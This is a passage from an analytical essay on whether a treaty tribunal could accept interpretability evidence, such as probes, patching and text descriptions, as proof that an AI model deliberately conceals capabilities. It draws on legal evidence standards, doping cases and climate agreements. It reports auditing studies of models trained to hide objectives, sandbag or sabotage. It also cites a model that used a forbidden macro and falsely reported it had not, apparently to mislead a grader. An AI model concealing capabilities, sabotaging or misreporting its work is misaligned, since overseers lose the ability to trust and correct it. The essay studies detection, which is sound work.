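| Linear probes | Accepted. Critics and users agree that a simple formula can read some information from activations. | Accepted for showing that information is present. Not accepted as proof of deception, because probes can fail on unfamiliar kinds of lie. | Good, if the inspectors kept the training prompts and have transcripts with known answers. |
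| SAEs | Disputed. Specialists disagree about whether models store concepts in the way the theory requires. | Accepted for exploring a model. Not accepted as proof, because retraining changes the dictionary and simple probes often do better. | Poor, unless similar entries reappear in retrained dictionaries. |
| Single neurons | Disputed. The main evidence on language models is only weeks old. | Not accepted. Good scores against random text don't show that a label can separate concealment from discretion. | Fair. Nobody has to train a dictionary, but the labels need testing. |
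| Activation patching | Accepted. Changing a value and watching the result is an ordinary experiment. | Probably accepted for showing that a value affects an output. Not accepted as proof of intent. | Very good. An expert with the model and the prompts can repeat it. |
| Attribution graphs | Partly accepted. It is unclear how faithfully a stand-in model shows the real model's steps. | Accepted as a source of hypotheses. Not accepted as proof. | Fair. An expert can test each important step in the real model. |
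| Text descriptions and the J-lens | Too new to say, though an outside team reproduced the lens's main findings. | Not accepted as proof. Descriptions contain invented details, and the lens probably gives many false positives. | Good for the lens, which is cheap to rebuild. Poor for statements about motive. |

Patching was the hardest method to judge. Barez and colleagues describe it as simple and say it gives direct causal evidence. But Lan and colleagues warn that the result can change with the choice of comparison prompt, so the inspectors should use several. The evidence seems to support saying only that patching is probably generally accepted.

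Lan and colleagues also argue that patching is unlikely to go away, along with other general approaches such as steering and circuit discovery. They are answering the objection that interpretability changes too quickly for anyone to standardise it, and they compare the field to software, where the tools change constantly but the rules of good coding last. The history of probes supports them. Their argument is a reason to expect the verdicts in the first two columns to change slowly, at least for probes and patching. It is not a reason to expect the same of the last column, because every new model needs a new probe.

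The same verdicts limit what the accused state can claim if it offers its own reading as a defence. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, so researchers could have missed something in the rest. They want researchers to report how much of the model they examined. Instead of "no deception circuit exists", the state would then say something like "we found none among the highest-scoring 10% of connections", and a tribunal shouldn't let it claim more than that.

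### Verdicts that depend on who counts

In Frye, Van Orsdel looked for acceptance among physiologists and psychologists, a much wider group than the people who gave lie-detector tests. A tribunal that defined the field as broadly might include statisticians and experts on causal inference. Patching's general acceptance would then be less secure, since people who share Méloux's concerns would ask how many other explanations fit the same result. The narrow claim that a value affected the answer would probably still be accepted, because it doesn't require the explanation to be unique.

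Whether the readability of single neurons is generally accepted depends most on how the field is defined. If the field consists of people who have recently published on the method, most would accept that neurons are largely readable, but many of them work at Goodfire or on projects linked to Anthropic. The idea has prominent critics among interpretability researchers as a whole. The definition also affects whether the principle behind text descriptions counts as accepted, since much of the experience with them is at Anthropic.

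Changing the definition of "the field" does not make any method generally accepted as proof of deliberate concealment. Even the inventors of text descriptions and the main users of SAEs look for confirmation by other means. If the inspectors limited "the field" to a method's most enthusiastic users, they would still struggle to find support for this use.

### Use as a lead and use as proof

The inspectors can reply that several leading companies use these methods, sometimes while auditing a model before release, and that it is hard to see what would count as acceptance if this doesn't.

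Companies' use of interpretability methods is evidence that they accept the methods for that use. Suppose an audit tool produces 100 leads, each takes an hour to check, and ten turn out to be real faults. The company would be sensible to keep using the tool, because 100 hours of checking found ten faults it might otherwise have missed. But a tribunal that treated every lead as proven would be wrong 90 times out of 100.

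Researchers themselves distinguish between using these methods to produce hypotheses and using them as evidence. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from their statistical demands because it is meant to produce hypotheses, not test them. Barez and colleagues, discussing whether a model is safe to use, write that mechanistic analysis is not sufficient evidence and needs behavioural testing alongside it. It would be odd to require less before finding that a state broke a treaty.

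Still, a company that cites internal readings when it declares a model safe is using them as more than a lead. If the accused state's own developer had used a probe to vouch for the model's honesty, the state would lose credibility by calling the inspectors' similar probe worthless. But one developer's inconsistency doesn't show whether the field accepts the method. The tribunal would learn more by ordering the developer to disclose how many of its own leads it had followed up, and how many of those had turned out to be right.

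## Using measured error rates to decide what a breach finding may rest on

A developer's record of how many leads turned out to be right is one kind of error rate. Judges applying Frye don't have to ask for error rates, but US federal judges have considered them since the Daubert decision of 1993. A tribunal could do the same and ask how often the inspectors' probe is wrong, rather than whether researchers accept it.

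### The Daubert factors and Rule 702

The Daubert case was about Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug that the plaintiffs blamed for birth defects. The trial judge applied Frye and excluded their expert evidence, which relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of earlier research. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was no longer the only test. According to the National Academies, the justices gave trial judges five factors to consider:

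1. whether anyone has tested the technique, or could test it;
2. whether it has been through peer review and publication;
3. its known or potential error rate;
4. whether there are standards and controls for using it;
5. how widely scientists accept it.

No single factor is decisive, and judges may add others. The plaintiffs still lost when the case returned to the appeal court, where the judges found that the experts had done their research for the lawsuit and that nobody had reviewed it.

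That objection applied to research on whether Bendectin can cause birth defects at all. Nobody can study a particular plaintiff's injury before it happens. Similarly, a tribunal can expect someone to have tested linear probes before the dispute, but it can't expect the inspectors to have fitted one to the accused state's model before they had access to it.

In a later case, *Joiner*, a man with lung cancer blamed chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on a study in which infant mice exposed to PCBs developed a different kind of cancer. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts, citing the "analytical gap" between their studies and their conclusion. An inspector who tests a probe on one kind of lie and then uses it to prove another leaves a similar gap.

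Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires experts to have enough data, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. Since a 2023 amendment, it has stated explicitly that the side offering an expert must show that the testimony is more likely than not to meet these requirements. The amendment also directs judges to stop experts from claiming more than their method supports. FBI chemists made such claims in most of the bullet-lead transcripts the FBI reviewed. "More likely than not" is the standard for hearing the evidence, and a tribunal could set a much higher one for finding a breach.

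### AI output without an expert

The federal committee on evidence rules has also drafted a rule for AI output presented without an expert to explain it. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example that no current rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. An inspector who read out a sentence from a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) without being able to explain how NLAs work would be doing much the same.

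Under the proposed Rule 707, output like this would have to meet the standards that Rule 702 sets for experts. In May 2025 the committee voted 8–1 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A year later, after mixed comments, the committee revised the draft but didn't advance it. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the members wanted technology experts to examine it first, at the committee's autumn meeting.

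Rule 707 may never take effect. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it was more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bellin thinks the existing rules mostly work, because they already require experts to show that their AI tools are reliable. Rule 702 is the closer model for a tribunal, because inspectors in a treaty dispute would normally bring an expert.

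The notes to the revised draft are still useful. They suggest that a judge check whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case, whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether someone can reproduce the output. They also warn about "function creep", or using a system for something its makers didn't intend, which is roughly what happens when a tool for exploring a model is used to prove a breach.

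The notes say that a court should usually reject a system's output if nobody can explain how the system reached it. However, the side offering the output may be able to overcome this with studies that show a low error rate and an expert who explains how the system was trained. This could matter for NLAs, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the half that writes the text as a black box. A tribunal following the draft could admit an NLA's descriptions if someone had shown that they were seldom wrong, but the evidence so far suggests that they are often wrong.

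### Does this suit a changing field better?

A test based on error rates lets a tribunal admit a two-month-old tool if someone has measured its errors, without waiting for a consensus that may arrive after researchers have moved on. The tribunal can apply the same standard to the fitted tool, which no scientific community will ever have an opinion about. It can also reject a popular method that nobody has tested, which would have excluded the sparse autoencoder (SAE) entry in the imagined ruling of July 2024.

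The main objection dates from the Daubert decision itself, when Chief Justice Rehnquist complained in a partial dissent that it would require judges to become "amateur scientists". Error rates make the task look easier than it is. A judge can understand "wrong 1% of the time" without any training, but has to know something about the field to ask what the researchers tested the probe on. The answer matters because a probe can perform differently on different kinds of lie. The deception probe that scored 0.84 on one kind and 0.13 on another has no single error rate.

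Daubert also doesn't help if nobody asks about a method's error rate. American courts regularly admitted bullet-lead evidence until 2003, ten years after the Supreme Court told federal judges in Daubert to consider error rates.

Daubert also makes rulings less predictable than Frye does. Under Frye, a published appeal decision on a technique can settle the matter for later trials. Under Daubert, appeal judges overturn a trial judge's ruling on an expert only for an abuse of discretion, so two judges can reach opposite conclusions about similar evidence and both be upheld. Two states accused based on the same kind of probe might reasonably object if the evidence were accepted against one and rejected against the other.

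Measured error rates seem a better test for interpretability methods than general acceptance, mainly because most of the uncertainty lies in the fitted tool. General acceptance is still useful as one of the five factors, because informed researchers may know of flaws in a test that a technique has passed.

### Tests in which somebody knows the answer

Researchers need ground truth to measure an error rate. They can get it by planting a behaviour in a model, then asking auditors who don't know what the behaviour is to find it.

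In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, the hidden-objective exercise, researchers trained a model on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which score another model's answers during training. The study listed 52 features that reward models supposedly score highly, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four human teams discovered this objective.

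AI agents have done much worse at the same game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved it 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Anthropic's later study used a different agent, so the 12–15% success rate it found for agents with an NLA isn't directly comparable.

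In the NLA study, SAEs didn't reliably help agents, with or without access to the training data. They picked out individual habits, such as the chocolate one, but not the idea behind them. NLAs did help agents that could search all the training data. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let agents search only the early training documents, which included the invented study, an ordinary text search worked well and the NLA added nothing. If the tribunal can order the state to hand over training data, searching it may be a better use of time than reading activations.

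Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the grading rules because they thought the earlier ones gave too little credit to agents that found the answer inside the model rather than in its training data. They calibrated the new rules against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand, and then froze the rules. This seems reasonable, but it means the inventors of the NLA helped decide what counted as success for it.

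A larger test gives less support to internal methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in 56 models, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and faking solutions to impossible coding problems. They trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

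| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone, all models | 35.5% |
| Chat and the best external tool, all models | 58.0% |
| Chat and "honesty steering", all models | 22.3% |
| Chat alone, easiest group of models | 40.2% |
| Chat and an internal tool, easiest group (average of five tools) | 46.9% |

The best external tool used a second AI model to write many pieces of text for the suspect model to continue. Internal tools helped somewhat on the easiest group of models, but did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone on models trained more strongly against confessing.

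Honesty steering is a causal intervention that pushes a model's activations towards those it has when it answers honestly. Steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false admissions. A tribunal should therefore be very wary of a confession that inspectors obtained by altering activations.

SAEs had one clear success. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when asked about specific laws. In one version, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE's entries for regulation and criticism of government suggested what to ask. With two of the external tools, the investigator found the scepticism in 15 of 16 attempts.

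A tribunal should not conclude from these results that inspectors never need internal access. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another 2025 game, this one about "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities. External access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models, and sandbagging is much closer to what the treaty forbids than flattery or a political bias.

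AuditBench also can't show how often an auditor wrongly flags a model with no planted behaviour, because every model in it has one. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included such models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two without that training. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and Bowman, who also judges models in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to judge the five.

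He identified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three guilty models and below 50% for each of the two innocent ones. One of the innocent models had given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, but he found no other clear examples of sabotage. The agent's own summary and scores exposed only one of the three guilty models, because averaging over thousands of transcripts hid the incriminating ones.

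This test examined the models' behaviour, not their activations. Two innocent models are also too few to measure a false positive rate, because an auditor who wrongly accused half of all innocent models would still have a one in four chance of clearing both.

### Planted behaviour and the natural kind

Sheshadri and colleagues think planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, which nobody meant to train into the model. Narrow training tends to change a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations, while a fault that develops over the whole of training might be spread more widely. Treutlein's team did not try to train its saboteur models to hide, and one of them wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic.

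The opposite is also plausible, because Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained their models to withstand questioning. A model that accidentally learned to conceal information might not have had this training, and might reveal it when someone asked the question differently.

The tools' success rate also depends heavily on how the researchers plant a behaviour. The average across all the tools was 51.3% when the researchers trained models on documents describing the behaviour and used the weaker training against confession. It was 22.2% when they used example conversations and the stronger training against confession. Nobody knows which method produces models more like the ones a treaty inspector would meet, so a tribunal shouldn't treat either figure as the detection rate for natural concealment.

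Auditors have found some faults that nobody planted, such as the mismatched training data that NLA readings led Anthropic to find. But the tribunal can't get an error rate from a success like this, because nobody knows how many similar faults the same audit missed.

In the treaty dispute, the inspectors can reduce the gap by planting concealment in copies of the accused state's own model, in several different ways, and reporting the worst detection rate as well as the average. They can measure the false positive rate more directly, without planting anything, by using transcripts from the real model in situations where it has nothing to hide.

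### What the 120 flags are worth

Suppose the inspectors have measured their probe's error rates on the state's current model, and it detects 95% of planted concealment and wrongly flags 1% of innocent transcripts. The probe flagged 120 of the 10,000 transcripts in the dispute. It would flag about 100 even if all of them were innocent.

To estimate how many transcripts contain real concealment, call the number x. The probe should flag 95% of those and 1% of the rest:

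0.95x + 0.01(10,000 − x) = 120.

This gives x ≈ 21. The probe would have caught about 20 of the 21, so only about 17% of the 120 flags would be correct. An expert who told the tribunal that the model had concealed something 120 times would be overstating the evidence in the way the 2023 amendment is meant to stop.

The result depends heavily on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | False flags if all 10,000 transcripts are innocent | Estimated real cases | Share of the 120 flags that are true |
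|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 116 | 92% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 74 | 59% |
| 1.0% | 100 | 21 | 17% |
| 1.1% | 110 | 11 | 8% |
| 1.2% | 120 | 0 | 0% |

The case against the state would disappear if the false-flag rate were 1.2% instead of 1.0%. If the inspectors got the 1% figure from 20 false flags among 2,000 innocent transcripts, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.5%. They would need about 38,000 innocent transcripts to narrow the margin to 0.1 percentage points either way. Those transcripts would also have to resemble the ones in dispute, since a test set with too few open refusals would make the rate look lower than it is.

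Even if the rate is exactly 1% and every transcript is innocent, the probe would flag 120 or more by chance about 3% of the time. To work out how likely the state is to be guilty, the tribunal would also have to consider how likely concealment was before anyone ran the probe, so the 3% figure doesn't mean that guilt is 97% likely.

The inspectors might reply that they don't need 120 real cases, or even 21, because one proven case could be enough if the treaty forbids deploying a model that deliberately conceals a capability. However, expecting 20 true flags doesn't prove that there is even one. All 20 depend on the same estimate of the error rate, and if that estimate is slightly too low, all 120 flags could be false.

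### Lead, corroboration or sole basis

A reading with a 17% chance of being right can still be useful, depending on what the tribunal does with it. The table lists three uses.

| Use | What the inspectors should have to show | What qualifies in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A lead for further inspection | A record of every lead and a way to check each one without relying on the tool | All the main methods, including SAEs, single neurons and text descriptions |
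| Corroboration of other evidence | Error rates measured on this model, and mistakes unlike those of the other evidence | Linear probes with controls, activation patching, and steps in an attribution graph that an expert has confirmed in the real model |
| The sole basis for a finding | Low error rates on cases like the one in dispute, a successful independent repeat, and tests that rule out innocent explanations | Nothing |

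The standard for a lead can be low. At the 1% rate, about 100 of the 120 transcripts would be innocent, and reading them all would take a few days. The standard should be higher if following the lead would require the state to disclose something valuable, such as its training data. The inspectors might then have to show that a check requiring less disclosure had failed to settle the matter.

Corroboration is more demanding because two pieces of evidence that fail for the same reason are worth little more than one. Suppose the inspectors read each of the 120 flagged transcripts to make sure it contains a denial, and try changing the prompt to get the model to do what it had said it couldn't. In tests with known answers, this second check confirmed 80% of real cases and only 5% of the transcripts the probe had wrongly flagged. It should confirm about 16 of the 20 true flags and 5 of the 100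 false ones. Of those 21 transcripts, about 76% would be real cases.

The second check also protects against an error in the probe's false positive rate. If all 120 flags were false, the check should confirm only about six of them, and it would be very unlikely to confirm 21 by chance.

If the inspectors didn't read the transcripts, the check would confirm many open refusals, because a model that openly refuses to do something dangerous also has the skill. These are the same transcripts that the probe tends to flag wrongly. If the check confirmed half of the false flags, there would be about 66 confirmations, only 24% of them real. With no real cases at all, there would still be about 60, so the tribunal could hardly tell the two situations apart.

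Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview, described by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, contains a real example of corroboration. The researchers had told the model not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions mentioned misleading a grader. The macro and the false statement are both visible in the script, so a tribunal wouldn't need the NLA to find that the model made a false report. The descriptions add some support for the claim that it did so on purpose, but nobody has measured how often such descriptions are wrong about motives, so text descriptions stay in the first row of the table.

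No method qualifies as the sole basis for a finding of deliberate concealment. Activation patching comes closest, but the denials it counts are evidence of the model's behaviour as much as of its internal workings, and they don't establish intent. A probe could qualify only after being tested on models that had learned to conceal things without anyone deliberately training them to, and whose concealment was later proved by other evidence. Researchers have few such examples.

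### Where others would draw the lines

Chris Potts, who for now prefers behavioural tests, might be stricter and allow internal readings only as leads. The AuditBench results give that position some support, since the best external tools did better than the internal ones.

Justice Stevens took a more lenient view in *Joiner*. He thought the majority was wrong to reject the studies one at a time, because experts may reasonably base a conclusion on all the evidence together. On that view, a probe, a patching experiment and an NLA description might jointly support a finding even if none could do so alone. This is persuasive if their errors are unrelated, but an open refusal could cause errors in all three.

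Under the notes to the draft of Rule 707, a breach finding could more easily rest on an internal reading alone. If a low error rate can make up for the lack of an explanation, a probe that had passed enough realistic tests could in principle be sufficient, even if no one understood why it worked. The disagreement with the table is then mostly about whether planted behaviours are realistic enough.

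A state that fears hidden capabilities may also want a lower standard of proof, because it thinks missing a real breach is worse than a false finding. The tribunal can make that choice explicit. It should find a breach when the probability is above 50% if it considers a false finding as bad as a missed breach, or above 90% if it considers a false finding nine times as bad. Measurements of the probe can help the tribunal estimate the probability, but not decide how much worse one mistake is than the other.

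## How existing agreements handle approved methods

The tribunal in the invented dispute has had to judge the inspectors' methods from first principles because the treaty has no rule about methods. Other agreements also cover measurements that scientists keep improving, and they differ widely in who can change a method.

### Methane under the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited industrial countries' combined emissions of several greenhouse gases. Countries calculate the total by multiplying their emissions of each gas by its global warming potential, which is how much a tonne of the gas warms the planet over 100 years compared with a tonne of carbon dioxide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, updates these potentials from time to time.

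Article 5.3 lets the parties revise the factors, but a revision applies only to commitment periods adopted after it. A commitment period is a run of years with its own emission targets, so a country knew which factors would apply before it accepted a target. Article 5.2 has the same rule for the methods used to estimate emissions.

| Rules | Factor for methane | One million tonnes of methane counts as |
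|---|---|---|
| Kyoto, 2008–2012 | 21 | 21 million tonnes of carbon dioxide |
| Kyoto, 2013–2020 | 25 | 25 million tonnes |
| Paris Agreement reporting | 28 | 28 million tonnes |

In 1995, the IPCC published a factor of 21 for converting tonnes of methane into equivalent tonnes of carbon dioxide. It had raised the factor to 25 by 2007, before the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period began. Countries still used 21 throughout that five-year period, so they counted each million tonnes of methane as 21 million tonnes of carbon dioxide instead of 25 million.

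The factor used to convert methane to its carbon dioxide equivalent can determine whether a country is in breach. Suppose a country has promised a 5% cut. It starts with 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 2 million of methane, and ends with 84 million and 2.4 million. With a factor of 21, its total falls from 142 to 134.4, a cut of 5.4%. With a factor of 25, its total falls from 150 to 144, a cut of 4%. The same emissions meet the target under the old factor but miss it under the new one. Kyoto's drafters accepted some inaccuracy so that a scientific update could not put a country in breach partway through a commitment period.

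The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own target, so it has no common commitment period. Its reporting rules, agreed in 2018, use the factors from the IPCC's 2013 report for converting other gases to carbon dioxide equivalents, and let the parties jointly adopt factors from a later report. New factors don't take effect automatically. In 2021 the IPCC published methane factors of about 27 for sources such as livestock and about 30 for fossil fuels, but the reporting factor stayed at 28.

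The Kyoto Protocol (United Nations, 1997) contains one reference that updates automatically. It defines "Montreal Protocol" as the 1987 ozone treaty "as subsequently adjusted and amended", so the reference includes any later change to that treaty.

### Approved tests in sport

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the World Anti-Doping Code, approves the tests and accredits the laboratories. A new version of the Code usually appears every six years, according to Sport Integrity Australia's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards*. The next one takes effect on 1 January 2027.

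WADA can change the technical rules much faster. It reissues the list of banned substances at least once a year, and its executive committee can approve new technical documents, which tell laboratories how to run and interpret tests, whenever it sees a need. For example, WADA consulted on a revised document on dried blood spots in January and June 2025 and brought it into force in January 2026 (WADA, 2025). Technical letters, which deal with narrower problems, normally apply as soon as WADA publishes them.

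A laboratory result alone can decide a doping case because the presence of a banned substance is a violation regardless of the athlete's intent. The inspectors in the treaty dispute must also prove intent.

### The growth hormone limits in Veerpalu

In January 2011 an official took blood from Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian cross-country skier and Olympic champion, and a laboratory in Cologne tested it for growth hormone. The body releases this hormone in pulses, and its level in the blood can vary 500-fold, so a high level does not prove doping. The test instead measures the ratio of one form of the hormone to the others. The body produces a mixture of forms, but injected growth hormone contains only that one, so an injection raises the ratio.

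The laboratory measured the ratio with two kits. WADA's "decision limits", above which a laboratory reports a positive result, were 1.81 for the first kit and 1.68 for the second. Laboratories divide each athlete's blood into an A sample and a B sample, and all four readings must exceed the limits. Veerpalu's readings ranged from 2.00 to 3.07.

The International Ski Federation banned Andrus Veerpalu for three years. Its doping panel thought it was in no position to review a method WADA had approved. Veerpalu appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which took the opposite approach in its March 2013 ruling, *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation*. The three arbitrators required the federation to prove to their "comfortable satisfaction" that the test was scientifically sound, a standard stricter than "more likely than not" but less strict than "beyond reasonable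 doubt".

Like Sheindlin in *Castro*, the arbitrators divided the question. They found the test itself reliable and the laboratory properly accredited. Veerpalu had argued that the test was a new method because the manufacturer had changed the coating of the test tubes after the laboratory's first accreditation. The arbitrators saw no good reason to think the coating had changed how the test worked enough to make it a new method. The judges in *Williams* took the extra copying cycles more seriously, but the defence in that case had expert evidence.

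The federation lost on the decision limits. WADA claimed the test was 99.99% specific, meaning it would flag only one clean athlete in 10,000. It had estimated the limits from the readings of 45 men for the first kit and 48 for the second. All were of African origin, because that group tended to have higher ratios and WADA wanted to be cautious.

If one clean athlete in 10,000 exceeds a limit, the expected number above it in a group of 48 is 0.0048. A group that small is not enough to observe the limit directly, so statisticians have to fit a curve to the ordinary readings and extend it to the extremes. Two curves that both fit the ordinary readings well may disagree there.

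WADA calculated the limits with a lognormal curve, then switched to a gamma curve to check them against later samples, because the lognormal curve fitted those samples badly. The arbitrators thought that the later samples would have produced significantly higher limits if WADA had kept the lognormal curve. They accepted that different data sets may need different curves, but the federation's experts had initially told them that WADA used the lognormal curve throughout. The federation disclosed the switch only in its final submission, six months after the hearing.

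The arbitrators also couldn't tell which samples WADA had left out as suspicious, or why. Other scientists had reviewed the assumptions behind the test, but the federation produced no evidence that anyone had reviewed the calculation of the limits.

The arbitrators overturned the ban, although they noted that many factors suggested Veerpalu had taken the hormone. The limits might have been right, but the federation had not proved it. A tribunal might likewise accept the technique behind the inspectors' concealment probe but reject its result because nobody had justified the pass mark.

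### New limits and old samples

Laboratories stopped reporting positive results for growth hormone, according to Diathesopoulou's *From Veerpalu to Lalluka*. But WADA encouraged testers to keep collecting blood during the break and store it for later analysis, The Sport Digest reported in *Human growth hormone testing poised to resume* (2014).

University teams in Montreal and Paris then analysed 21,943 samples collected between 2009 and 2013. They explained which results they had left out, and their paper passed peer review. In June 2014, fifteen months after the ruling, WADA published new limits.

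WADA used them against Juha Lallukka, a Finnish skier who had tested positive in September 2011. Two Finnish bodies had cleared him because of the Veerpalu decision. A different panel of the Court of Arbitration for Sport found in *CAS 2014/A/3488 World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Juha Lallukka* (2014) that the new study had resolved the earlier objections. The Associated Press (2014) reported that he received a two-year ban.

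| | First kit | Second kit |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in 2010 | 1.81 | 1.68 |
| Limits in 2014, according to the Lallukka ruling | 1.81 | 1.87 |
| Veerpalu, A sample | 2.62 | 3.07 |
| Veerpalu, B sample | 2.73 | 2.00 |
| Lallukka, A sample | 3.74 | 2.82 |
| Lallukka, B sample | 3.44 | 2.65 |

The Sport Digest gives slightly higher figures for 2014: 1.84 and 1.91. Veerpalu's lowest reading exceeds the second kit's new limit under either set of figures, so the better study would probably not have helped him.

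Lallukka objected that WADA was applying limits from 2014 to blood taken in 2011. The arbitrators replied that a decision limit is evidence that an athlete broke a rule, not part of the rule itself, so the ban on retroactive laws didn't apply. His readings were above both sets of limits anyway.

The same reasoning wouldn't work for methane, because Kyoto's conversion factor is part of a country's commitment. A new factor changes how much the country promised, whereas a new decision limit only changes how well someone can tell whether an athlete cheated. A treaty that forbids concealment without specifying a probe score would let inspectors use a better probe on old transcripts, but if it forbids any model that scores above 0.7 on a named probe, replacing the probe changes what the treaty requires.

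Treating the limits as mere evidence could leave athletes with no number to rely on. In February 2014, between the two skiers' cases, another panel upheld a doping charge against the cyclist Patrik Sinkewitz. His readings, from 2.34 to 3.16, were well above the limits, and the panel relied on laboratory experts who considered them clearly abnormal whatever the exact limits were. Diathesopoulou points out that a panel reasoning this way could also find against an athlete whose readings were below the limits.

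### The presumption that approved methods are valid

WADA also changed the Code. According to iNADO, an association of national anti-doping organisations, an early draft would have barred any challenge to the scientific validity of an approved, peer-reviewed method. iNADO thought this was partly a response to Veerpalu. The final version, in force from 2015, presumed such methods and limits to be valid but let an athlete try to prove otherwise.

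WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) keeps that presumption in Article 3.2.1. An athlete who wants to challenge a method must first notify WADA, which then has ten days to join the case. If the case is before the Court of Arbitration for Sport and WADA asks for a scientific expert, the panel must appoint one.

The condition for the presumption has become easier to meet. In 2015 a method needed both consultation with the relevant scientists and peer review. Under the 2027 text either is enough. This change seems to have been made by the 2021 Code, because WADA's comparison of the two texts marks no difference on this point. The limits in Veerpalu were not shown to have been peer reviewed, so they would have failed the 2015 condition, but they could pass the current one if WADA had consulted the relevant scientists.

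That could well have changed the result. Veerpalu won because the federation couldn't explain how WADA had set the limits. Under the present rule, he would have to show that the limits were probably unsound, and WADA holds most of the data he would need. Diathesopoulou asks whether the right to challenge is an "illusion of fairness", since athletes don't have WADA's laboratories and resources.

Under the draft *International Standard for Laboratories* for 2027, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) monitors each laboratory's performance through a quality-assessment scheme, but outsiders may not demand the results. A tribunal judging an interpretability probe by its error rates would want that kind of record. WADA also sends some technical notes to laboratories in confidence.

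The same draft's rules on updates generally favor athletes. If a new technical document lowers a limit, laboratories may not apply the lower limit to samples collected before the document's effective date. If it raises a limit, athletes benefit from the higher limit as soon as WADA approves the document, even before it takes effect. But an athlete can't escape a positive result by showing that the laboratory ignored a requirement that WADA has since abolished.

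The 2027 Code also excludes one method by name. Article 3.2 lets parties prove facts by "any reliable means", but WADA's comment on it now adds that lie-detector results are not reliable scientific evidence. Lie detectors are successors to the blood pressure test rejected in Frye a century earlier.

### Inspectors' equipment under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has separate procedures for inspectors' instruments and reference data. Under the treaty's Verification Annex, its secretariat prepares and updates a list of equipment, which the member states approve. An inspected state can't keep approved equipment off a site, but it may check each item on arrival and refuse any that doesn't match the approved description. It therefore has little room to argue during an inspection that an approved type of instrument is scientifically unsound.

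Inspectors identify a chemical largely by comparing its measurements with those of known substances. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the inspections, keeps a database of these reference measurements. Laboratories contribute data, specialists check it, and the Executive Council of 41 member states approves additions. New entries let inspectors identify more chemicals without changing their instruments or amending the treaty.

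Requiring governments to approve changes can delay them, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of named chemicals show. The nerve agent used to poison Sergei and Yulia Skripal in England in March 2018 was not on those lists. Laboratories working for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirmed what it was within weeks, but the member states didn't add its chemical family until November 2019. The Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, so using the agent was illegal even before it was listed.

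The Convention requires that at least two approved laboratories analyze samples sent off-site. The second laboratory protects an accused state from one laboratory's mistakes, but not from an error in a method they both use.

### "State of the art" in the EU's AI rules

Article 55 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires companies to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, but the Act doesn't list approved methods.

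Until the EU has a formal standard, companies may show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Those that don't follow it must find another adequate way to show that they comply. The code calls for state-of-the-art evaluations. Its examples include benchmarks, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, which mostly examine a model's behavior.

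Article 55 doesn't mention activations, so it neither requires a company to use a probe nor rules one out. The Act separately allows the European Commission to conduct its own evaluations of a model and to request access to it, including its source code.

The meaning of "state of the art" can change without a vote, as soon as researchers find something better. But a company may not know what the phrase requires until a regulator disagrees with the company's interpretation. The phrase can also cover a method that later disappoints. For example, in July 2024 a regulator could reasonably have counted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as state of the art.

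The word "standardised" limits this somewhat, because standardising a protocol takes time. It also makes the requirement harder to apply to interpretability, where the leading tools are not standardised and may have surpassed any that are.

### Predictability, speed and openness to challenge

| Agreement | Who changes the method | Predictability | Speed | Openness to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
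| Kyoto Protocol | The parties | Very high, since countries know the factor before they accept a target | Slow, and only for later targets | Low, because newer science is no defence |
| Paris Agreement | The parties | High, until they agree on a switch | Slow, though they needn't wait for a new period | Low for the common reporting factor |
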